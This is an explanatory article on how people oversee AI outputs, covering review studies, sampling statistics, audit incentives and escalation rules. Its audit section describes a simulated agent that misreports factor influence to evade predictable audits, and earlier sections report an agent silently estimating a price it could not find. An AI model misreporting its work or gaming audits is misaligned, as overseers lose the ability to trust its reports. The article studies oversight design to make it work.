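*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) compared physicians at UC San Diego Health who had access to AI drafts with colleagues who did not. Access was associated with a 22% increase in reading time, replies that were about 18% longer, and no significant change in reply time. Physicians with a draft had to read the AI's answer as well as the patient's message, and this extra reading used up whatever time the draft saved in typing.

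*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024), a study at Stanford, also found no change in reply time. Clinicians used the drafts for about a fifth of messages on average. They reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, which matters in a job that many people leave because of the paperwork, and patients may also have liked the longer replies. But a hospital that bought the software to save clinicians time would not have saved any. Both studies tested models from 2023. Better drafts should need less editing, but clinicians would still have to read them.

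Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to answer simulated messages with the help of AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Physicians may check drafts more carefully in practice, where a mistake could harm a real patient, or less carefully at the end of a day with fifty messages waiting.

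### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent's answer can be harder to check than a draft letter, because the agent may have made the mistake twenty steps earlier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser, keeps a written record of its steps with screenshots, and lets the user take over at any point.

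In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, correct and question it. Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and the final answer was wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

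Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter versions. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a written answer with links to the evidence, and the third was a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants now judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

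| Design | Wrong answers identified | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked evidence | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks differed between designs, which may account for some of the gap. Participants' written comments also help explain it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent misreads a price in step nine.

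The third study compared the original record with an improved interface built around the checklist. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a target of five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73% with the original record and 77% with the improved interface, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the improved interface and 271 with the original record.

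According to the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers they judged with each interface (54%). Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the original. Among participants who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability". In a survey of finance professionals by the software company Sage, also described in Accounting Today, 71% said they would veto a tool that was right 99% of the time if it could not produce a readable account of its reasoning. Such an account has other uses, such as explaining a decision to an auditor. But a manager who accepts a less accurate tool to get one may end up with more errors while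 feeling more confident that there are none.

These studies were small, and the participants checked tasks that someone else had chosen. A person booking their own holiday may be more careful. But many participants in the third study checked an answer by doing the task themselves, and several said they would never go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Why people miss errors

Over-reliance is the obvious explanation, and some of the clearest evidence for it comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%,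 and even the most experienced only 46%.

People can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than most of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they took longer over each case. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

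Results from other fields are similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a reviewer to an AI service can therefore lower accuracy if the AI is already better than the reviewer at the task. This does not always happen, because results varied widely between tasks.

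A reviewer may also miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who hardly ever find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

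Some of those misses may come from pressing the wrong key. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Later experiments with images more like airport baggage found that people still missed many rare targets even with the chance to correct themselves. Reading a contract differs from looking for a hammer, so the exact percentages don't apply. Still, anyone who measures a catch rate in a trial where half of the outputs are wrong should expect a lower rate in a service where one in a hundred is wrong.

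If AI errors become ten times rarer and the catch rate stays the same, each hour of checking prevents a tenth as many errors. If the catch rate also falls, it prevents even fewer. A falling catch rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, because in Lijo's model of search, a rational reviewer also spends less time on outputs that are less likely to be wrong. It becomes a problem when reviewers underestimate how common errors are.

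Lijo tested that case on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may respond less sharply, but nothing else about the briefs or the reviewer changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of a mistaken belief.

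### What an approval rate can reveal

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests before approving them.

They may well do so, but the figure doesn't prove it, because a careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose five requests in a hundred are bad. A user who refuses all five, and two harmless ones out of caution, approves 93%. A user who refuses seven at random also approves 93%, but on average stops only 7% of the bad requests.

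A company would get better evidence by planting requests known to be bad and counting how many the user refuses. It could also have an expert check a batch of approved requests for ones the user should have stopped. Very short response times can help, since nobody reads a forty-line script in one second. Another test is whether users refuse risky requests more often than safe ones. If the two refusal rates are the same, the user's clicks contain no information about risk, and the company could remove the prompt to save time.

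Even a fall in the number of approvals is hard to interpret. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which might be better or worse supervision depending on what they notice.

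### Does requiring a human make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also cause harm. An agency can defend a flawed or contested algorithm on the ground that a human makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human rather than on whoever chose the system.

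Michigan has promised to involve a person in every finding of unemployment fraud. That promise is valuable if the reviewer overturns false accusations, but if the reviewer accepts nearly all of them, the state's process becomes easier to defend and the accused are no better off. Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned oversight works. Green would also let the public review and reject the agency's case.

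Defenders of human oversight can reply that most failures come from bad working conditions. A reviewer with a confusing screen, no training and no power to reject the AI's output will fail, but all three conditions can be changed. The evidence for this argument is uneven.

Changes to the interface can help, though the obvious ones sometimes don't. The checklist in the agent studies made people faster and more confident without raising the catch rate. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that force people to think, for example by making them decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's answer, but participants liked them less. They also take up reviewer time, so a service that adopts them gets better review but becomes slower.

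Some indirect evidence supports training reviewers. Experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than beginners did, and telling reviewers the AI's true error rate should prevent the kind of mistake Lijo produced. But it is unclear how far a short course can substitute for years of practice.

Even catching every error achieves nothing if the reviewer has no authority to refuse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can carry on after a reviewer records a rejection, from an effective gate, where the rejection stops it. A company can test which it has by having a reviewer reject something and checking whether it goes ahead. Formal authority may still not be enough, since a doctor who may refuse any prescription renewal but must clear sixty an hour has very little practical freedom to refuse.

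The reply shows that Green's first objection does not always hold, but it does not meet his demand for evidence. If review works only under good conditions, whoever relies on it should have to show that those conditions exist and that reviewers catch errors.

European law goes part of the way. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

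- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

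Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require full review, so partial supervision may be enough. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for areas such as policing and border control.

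The article addresses several of Green's concerns, including over-reliance. But overseers can be aware of over-reliance and still fall into it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. A provider could supply the training, the warnings and the stop button, and the overseers could still miss half of the errors.

### Paying for the review and getting the errors anyway

In the 60-minute job from the worked example, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and each escaped error wastes 2,000 minutes. If the only reliable way to check an answer is to redo the task, as many participants in the agent study did, a review takes the full 60 minutes. If reviewers also catch 54% of errors, as those participants did, each case takes about 106 minutes on average, including the time wasted by escaped errors. The average would be 100 minutes if the AI's work were released unchecked, and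 64 if a person did the job without AI.

With full review, the firm loses all the time that the AI was supposed to save. More errors also get through, since 2.3% of its outputs still go out wrong, compared with 0.2% when a person works alone.

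## What can checking a random sample establish?

Suppose a prescription service like the one in Utah handles 10,000 renewals a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Doctors who read a random 5% of the files will see only about five of the 100 bad renewals, so the other 95 still go out. But the doctors can use those 500 files to estimate how often the service errs. The prospect of a check may also make someone more careful if they stand to lose from a bad finding.

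### What a clean sample proves

If the doctors find no errors, they can rule out a high error rate, but not the possibility that the service sometimes errs. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − q)^n. At an error rate of 1%, 300 outputs are all correct just under 5% of the time. A company that finds no errors in 300 random checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the service's error rate is below 1%.

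The exact limit after n clean checks is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical studies in which no patient has the side effect of interest. For more than about 30 checks, the limit is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, drug companies should use this rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

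| Clean checks | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Reviewer time at two minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

With the costs in Lijo's worked example, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

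The limit depends on how many outputs someone checks, and hardly at all on their share of the total. A 5% sample of 1,000 renewals is 50 files, and if all of them are clean, the error rate could still be almost 6%. A 5% sample of 600,000 renewals is 30,000 files, which, if all clean, are enough to support a claim that the error rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. A rule that sets only a percentage, such as the 5–10% planned for the last phase in Utah, therefore guarantees little evidence about the error rate while the service is small. Even if every output were checked, a service with 1,000 outputs a month would need two and a half years to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

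The test is also hard to pass. A service with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 checks without an error. After one error, the company can still claim a rate below 1%, but it would need about 475 checks in total, because the limit rises to about 4.7/n. It should choose the number of checks in advance. A service that is wrong exactly 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample of 300 in ten attempts, and a company that reports only that sample will mislead its customers.

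### Who picked the sample, and would they have noticed?

The calculation assumes that reviewers check a random sample of outputs. If staff pick the files that are quickest to read, or the vendor picks which ones to send, a bad service can produce a clean sample. The calculation also assumes that the system and its caseload stay the same. Clean checks from March are evidence about that month's software and patients. If the vendor replaces the model after 20,000 clean checks, the company has to start counting again.

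The third assumption is that the reviewer recognises errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of tests, an automated check passed all 100 conversations. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate below 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

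The automated check had passed every conversation because it failed one only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. In another set of 220 conversations, an AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected those notes to the pass-or-fail decision. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a study finds no side effects, readers ask how thorough its detection methods were. The same question applies to an automated check that finds no failures.

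Even a competent reviewer biases the estimate. The error rate that a reviewer reports is, on average,

catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Missed errors make the service look better than it is. The participants who checked an AI agent's finished answers in the Magentic-UI study caught 54% of the wrong ones. With reviewers like them, 300 clean checks support a claim of only about 1.8%.

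False alarms make the service look worse than it is, and when errors are rare, false alarms matter more than missed errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. If the true error rate is 1%, the reviewer will report an error rate of about 1.8%, and more than half of the reported errors will be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where an AI model labels sampled posts to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break the rules. If that share is 0.1%, a labeller that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless posts produces about as many false detections as real ones.

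A company that knows both rates can reverse the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction turns the reviewer's 1.8% back into 1%. But the company must first measure the two rates, by planting known errors or having a better-informed expert repeat some of the checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the checker is weak. If a reviewer catches 20% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of correct outputs, the formula divides by 5%, so a chance change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the answer by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate if the checker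 never flags anything, as with the coffee-ordering agent.

### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

Because systems and caseloads change, many organisations will want to keep sampling after the first clean batch. If a service produces 1,000 outputs a day and 1% are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random 20 each day will find an average of 1.4 errors in a week's 140 checks. The company could investigate whenever the weekly count reaches five, which would happen by chance in about one week in 73 if the error rate is still 1%.

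Then a software update triples the error rate to 3%. The reviewer now finds about four errors a week on average, and the count reaches five in only 41% of weeks. The company takes about two and a half weeks on average to notice, and by then the update has caused about 340 extra errors. There is a 12% chance that it still hasn't noticed after four weeks.

That assumes a reviewer who catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the average wait grows from 17 days to 28. A smaller rise takes longer to detect. If the error rate goes from 1% to 1.5%, even a perfect reviewer needs almost four months on average. Checking 100 outputs a day instead of 20, and raising the threshold to 14 errors a week, would reveal the tripling within the first week more than 90% of the time.

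Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off between false alarms and delay. With a threshold of four errors a week, the company would notice the tripling sooner but would also look for a fault in many more normal weeks. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases changes to an AI system because they did well in offline tests. The company runs a live experiment on a random share of those releases to see whether the tests still predict real results. In the paper's analysis, the statistical guarantees hold for any share above zero, and a larger share mainly produces results sooner. A company with few releases needs a high share, because otherwise it would hardly ever get a result.

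Pinterest has far more data. It labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of three policies that Dobi and colleagues describe, and can reliably detect a relative change of 5–6.5% from one week to the next. Few organisations could pay people to make that many checks, so the alternative is to learn more from each check.

### Checking risky cases more often

Suppose 10% of a service's outputs are risky and the rest are routine. If 10% of the risky outputs and 0.5% of the routine ones are wrong, the overall error rate is 1.45%. A random sample of 400 outputs would contain about 40 risky ones and about six errors in total. A reviewer who instead checked 128 risky outputs and 272 routine ones could expect to find about 14 errors.

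Dividing 14 by 400 gives 3.5%, which is much too high because the sample contains too many risky cases. The company has to *reweight* by estimating the error rate in each group separately and then combining the two rates using the groups' true proportions, 10% and 90%. The result is as precise as a plain random sample of about 650, with almost 40% fewer checks.

The split of 128 and 272 comes from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. To estimate an overall average as precisely as possible, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

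size of the group × standard deviation within it ÷ √(cost of one check)

For an error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is 0.30 for the risky group and about 0.07 for the routine one. The risky group is a ninth as large but more than four times as variable, so it gets about a third of the checks. The routine group gets the other two thirds because it contains nine in ten outputs, so a small mistake in estimating its error rate has a large effect on the estimated total.

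Pinterest does something similar for individual posts. It selects each post with a probability proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an AI model, then weights the sampled posts in its estimate to correct for their unequal chances of selection. For the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval became 63% wider. The bias stays small only because every post has some chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. In another simulation, weighting posts by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as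 wide as weighting them by the score itself, because a single violation among the posts that looked safe could then change the estimate substantially.

### Many AI labels and a few human ones

An AI reviewer can check every output cheaply, but its verdicts are biased by an unknown amount. People can measure that bias by checking a random sample. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 4.0% of a service's 50,000 outputs. An expert examines a random 1,000 of them and finds that 2.0% are wrong, while the AI had flagged 3.7% of the same 1,000. The AI reviewer therefore overstates the error rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 4.0 − 1.7 = 2.3%.

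Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its precision depends on how closely the AI's verdicts follow the expert's, because the expert's sample only has to measure the difference between them. A newer version gives the AI's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, so a company can largely ignore an AI reviewer that turns out to be useless.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, combine this method with Neyman's rule. They consider an organisation that wants to estimate many averages at once and has to decide which should get more human labels, meaning individual human answers or verdicts. The best split depends on how much variation in the human answers the AI's predictions leave unexplained. Nobody knows that in advance, so their procedure estimates it from the labels collected so far and assigns the next label to the average with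 the largest estimated improvement per unit of cost.

They compared the procedure with splitting the human labels equally between questions, using the AI correction in both cases. On 100 simulated questions, where the quality of the AI's predictions varied widely, the procedure matched the accuracy of the equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, where GPT-4.1 mini predicted each respondent's answers, it needed up to 4.5% fewer.

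The second figure is the better guide to what an organisation could expect, though neither experiment measured the error rate of an AI service. The survey questions differed less in difficulty than the simulated ones. Even an allocation based on every question's true difficulty from the start would have reduced the error by only about 9% at 2,000 labels. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split did better. With so few answers, a yes-or-no question can look settled because the first respondents happened to agree, and the procedure then moves on too early. Ye and colleagues found larger gains when they made some questions more important or more expensive than others. A company whose errors are spread fairly evenly, or that can make only a few hundred checks, may as well sample at random.

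AI labels can also shorten the wait before an alarm, though perhaps not by much. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a question-answering model with one human label and 15 AI labels at each step. From step 200, they gave it questions it could not answer, and its average error over the run so far crossed the permitted limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding the AI labels brought it forward to about step 500, or to about step 450 with the strongest AI labeller they tried.

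### When the prospect of a check changes behaviour

Checking a sample can protect even the outputs that nobody reads if it makes someone more careful with all of them. Economists study this as *costly state verification*, where one party knows something that another can confirm only by paying for an inspection. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an American benefit programme that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't afford to investigate every applicant, but it can investigate some and punish those it catches lying.

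Cheating stops paying when

chance of inspection × penalty > gain from cheating

China fines companies between five and ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. Even if all that turnover were profit, a company would lose money on average if the authorities inspected more than one in five such exports at the lower fine, or more than one in ten at the higher. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, inspecting about one car in 20 is enough to make evasion lose money on average.

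By the same arithmetic, random checks deter careless work less effectively, because an honest mistake looks like a careless one. Suppose a contractor's staff review an AI's outputs. If they read carefully, 1% of the approved outputs are wrong; if they approve everything unread, 5% are, and the contractor saves $2 per output. The client rechecks a random 5% and recognises 80% of the errors in it. Skipping the reading adds four errors per hundred outputs, but the client finds an average of only 0.16 of them. To outweigh the $200 saved, the penalty would have to exceed $1,250 for each error found. At $1,250 per error, even a careful contractor would pay an average of 50 cents per output in penalties, and would presumably charge the client for it.

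Better evidence makes the penalty more reasonable. If records always showed whether someone had read the file, the client could penalize the skipping itself, and just over $40 for each skipped file it found would be enough.

The contractor must also be unable to predict which outputs the client will recheck. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audit when an agent is trying to game them. Letting the audited party influence the selection causes a similar problem. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) simulated an agent that had to report how much each factor had influenced an answer, choosing its reports purely to maximise its score. When factors with higher reported influence were more likely to be audited, the agent reported no influence for 37% of the factors. When the selection did not depend on the reports,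 it reported truthfully on all of them. A mixed rule, in which at least 10% of the auditing was independent of the reports, restored about 98% of truthful reporting. This is a good reason to keep a small random sample even where most checks go to cases that look risky.

### Do larger penalties help?

In the model of Das and colleagues, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the organisation doing the auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a drawback to large penalties, because its auditor also responds to incentives. When large penalties make cheating rare, an auditor who gains only from catching cheats has less reason to check.

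Suppose an auditor gains 10 points for catching misconduct and loses 2 points for each audit. A worker gains 2 points from cheating and loses 20 if the auditor checks. In the only equilibrium, the worker behaves well 80% of the time and the auditor checks 10% of the work, and neither would do better by changing strategy alone. If the penalty doubles to 40 points, the auditor checks only 5% of the work, but the worker still behaves well 80% of the time. To reduce cheating in this simple game, the organisation has to lower the auditor's loss per audit or raise the reward for each catch.

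The two papers disagree because Das and colleagues assume that the organisation sticks to the audit rate it commits to. In practice, an organisation that finds nothing wrong for a year may be tempted to lower the rate. Writing the rate into the contract reduces that temptation.

### Who can respond

A vendor can respond to audits by testing its software more thoroughly, declining difficult cases or delaying an update. A contractor can give its reviewers more time. An employee who checks AI work can read more carefully, which helps in the situation Huang and colleagues describe, where the worker checks too little because the employer bears most of the loss from mistakes. A patient who would otherwise hide a side effect to get a prescription renewed might reconsider if the clinic compared some answers with medical records, though few clinics would want to fine their patients.

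An AI model whose parameters stay fixed, by contrast, will make the same errors whether doctors read 5% of its renewals or half of them. Agarwal and colleagues say that training "incentivizes" a behaviour only in the sense that it makes the behaviour more likely. In their experiments, one model wrote programs, a second decided whether to flag them as wrong, and training used the results of these audits to change both models. These changes reduced plausible but wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried.

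A partial exception is that a model can react to a description of audits in its instructions. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, language models that saw an explicit table of rewards changed their reports when the audit rule changed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes telling an agent about its pay and authority for the same reason. But the model is then responding to the text, and would presumably respond the same way if nobody ever carried out an audit.

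If the model is fixed, the people who run it have to act on what the checks find. They can retrain the model, withdraw it, restrict it to easier cases or go back to reviewing everything. It helps to decide beforehand which findings will lead to which action. In the service with 20 checks a day, finding a fifth error in one week doesn't help users unless someone has the authority to reverse the update that caused it.

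## When should the system hand a case to a person?

An escalation trigger is meant to send reviewers the dangerous cases, since a random sample contains mostly harmless ones. In the running example, a job takes a person 60 minutes, 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and each uncaught error wastes 2,000 minutes. If a trigger flags 20% of cases and those cases contain 90% of the errors, the average time per case is about 37 minutes, compared with 64 for a person working alone and 65.4 for full review.

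Out of every 100 cases, the reviewer spends 900 minutes on the 20 flagged ones, which contain 4.5 errors on average. The reviewer catches 3.6 of these errors and repairs them in 36 minutes, while the 0.9 they miss waste 1,800 minutes. The 80 unreviewed cases contain half an error on average, which wastes another 1,000 minutes. The total is 3,736 minutes, or 37.4 minutes per case.

### The escalation rule

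If a case has a probability p of being wrong, letting the AI decide loses p × c on average, where c is the cost of an escaped error. Sending the case to a reviewer costs the review time, r. Some loss also remains, because the reviewer catches only a share s of errors, and each of those takes R minutes to repair. The system should therefore escalate when

p × c > r + p × (s × R + (1 − s) × c)

With the example's values, this means escalating any case the AI is more than 2.8% likely to get wrong. This threshold equals the break-even error rate for the whole service, but p is now the risk of error in one case. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time overall may be almost certain to get some cases right and little better than a guess on others.

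An early version of this rule comes from C. K. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which is about machines that read printed characters, some blurred by worn type or electrical noise. Such a machine could refuse to name a character, which engineers call a *reject option*. Chow looked for decisions that would minimize the expected loss, and also for those that would minimize the error rate at a given rejection rate.

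If the person who receives the rejected case is always right, the system should reject a case when its chance of being wrong is greater than the penalty for rejecting divided by the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for rejecting is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The estimate only has to be on the correct side of that threshold, since the machine should answer at either 88% or 96%. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any measure of loss, which allows some errors to be worse than others. A clinic could then escalate a blood thinner renewal and release an antihistamine renewal, even if the machine is equally likely to be wrong about both.

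A less reliable helper should get fewer cases. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies an AI agent that can pass its task to a more senior agent, the helper. At the last step, the agent should escalate if its chance of being right is lower than the helper's chance minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If the helper is right 95% of the time and escalating costs 2% as much as an error, the agent should escalate when its own chance of being right is below 93%.

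### How good does the trigger have to be?

The 37-minute average depends on a very good trigger, one that puts 90% of the errors in the flagged fifth of cases. If that share falls to 70%, the average rises to 53 minutes. At about 57%, the advantage over a person working alone disappears. At 20%, the trigger is no better than random selection, and the average is back to 93 minutes.

The company must also decide how many cases to flag. The table shows a hypothetical trigger that flags the riskiest cases first, so each additional case is less likely to contain an error than the one before.

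| Cases flagged | Errors among them | Escaped errors after review | Minutes per case, reviewing the AI's work | Minutes per case, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 3.0% | 62 | 53 |
| 10% | 75% | 2.0% | 45 | 31 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.4% | 37 | 23 |
| 40% | 97% | 1.1% | 41 | 29 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 65 | 64 |

Flagging more cases lets fewer errors escape, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Raising the share of flagged cases from 20% to 40% adds 20 cases per hundred, and only 1.75% of those added cases are wrong. This error rate is below the break-even rate, so the average time goes up.

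A company with a fixed limit on escaped errors can use the same table to find its *review burden*, the share of outputs a person must check to stay within the limit. The burden is 10% for a limit of 2% and 100% for a limit of 1%. Review can't achieve a limit of 0.5% here, because the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors even when they check every output.

The last column shows what happens if the person ignores the AI's output and does the flagged cases by hand. In the flagged fifth, 22.5% of outputs are wrong. Reviewing one of them takes 137 minutes on average, including time lost to errors the reviewer misses, while doing the job by hand takes 64. Flagged cases are probably harder than average, but even if they took a person twice as long, doing them by hand would be slightly better than reviewing. If flagged cases are no harder than the rest, the limits of 2.8% and 4.7% found earlier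 for the whole service also apply to each case, and a person should do any case with an error risk above 4.7% by hand.

### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. A clinic can send every blood thinner renewal to a doctor, a bank can hold every transfer above a certain sum, and a help desk can pass on every message that contains the word "lawyer". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that a filter that works separately from the AI can be combined with any model and makes it clear why a case was held back. But it ignores what the AI produced, so it often chooses cases less well. Many rules also select cases by how serious an error would be rather than how likely it is. A mistake on a large transfer would cost more, but it isn't necessarily more likely.

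Confidence thresholds instead rely on an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. The AI scores its confidence in each output, and outputs below a certain score go to a person. A company can set a higher threshold for larger sums.

Disagreement between answers is another signal that a case may need a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model answers the same question several times and the system counts how many answers agree. The system can also compare answers from different models. Either method uses more computing but no reviewer time until a case is escalated. Answers that agree can still be wrong, because a model can repeat its own mistake and models trained on similar data may make the same one.

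All of these triggers pick out cases that are risky for the AI, but they don't measure whether a person would do better. If an AI has a 70% chance of reading a blurred X-ray correctly and the radiologist has a 60% chance, the case should stay with the AI despite its low confidence. If the chances on another X-ray are 90% for the AI and 99% for the radiologist, handing it over may be worthwhile. A confidence threshold of 80% would misroute both cases, sending the first to the radiologist and leaving the second with the AI.

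Methods for *learning to defer* train a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. Saketos and colleagues explain that Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a predictor and a deferral rule together, so that the predictor could specialise in the cases it would keep. The training requires records of how people decided similar cases, and a rule that suits one radiologist may not suit another. Hendrickx and colleagues note that when both parts are trained together, even a slight change in the penalty for an error or a rejection means retraining the whole model.

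### Dividing cases between AI and people

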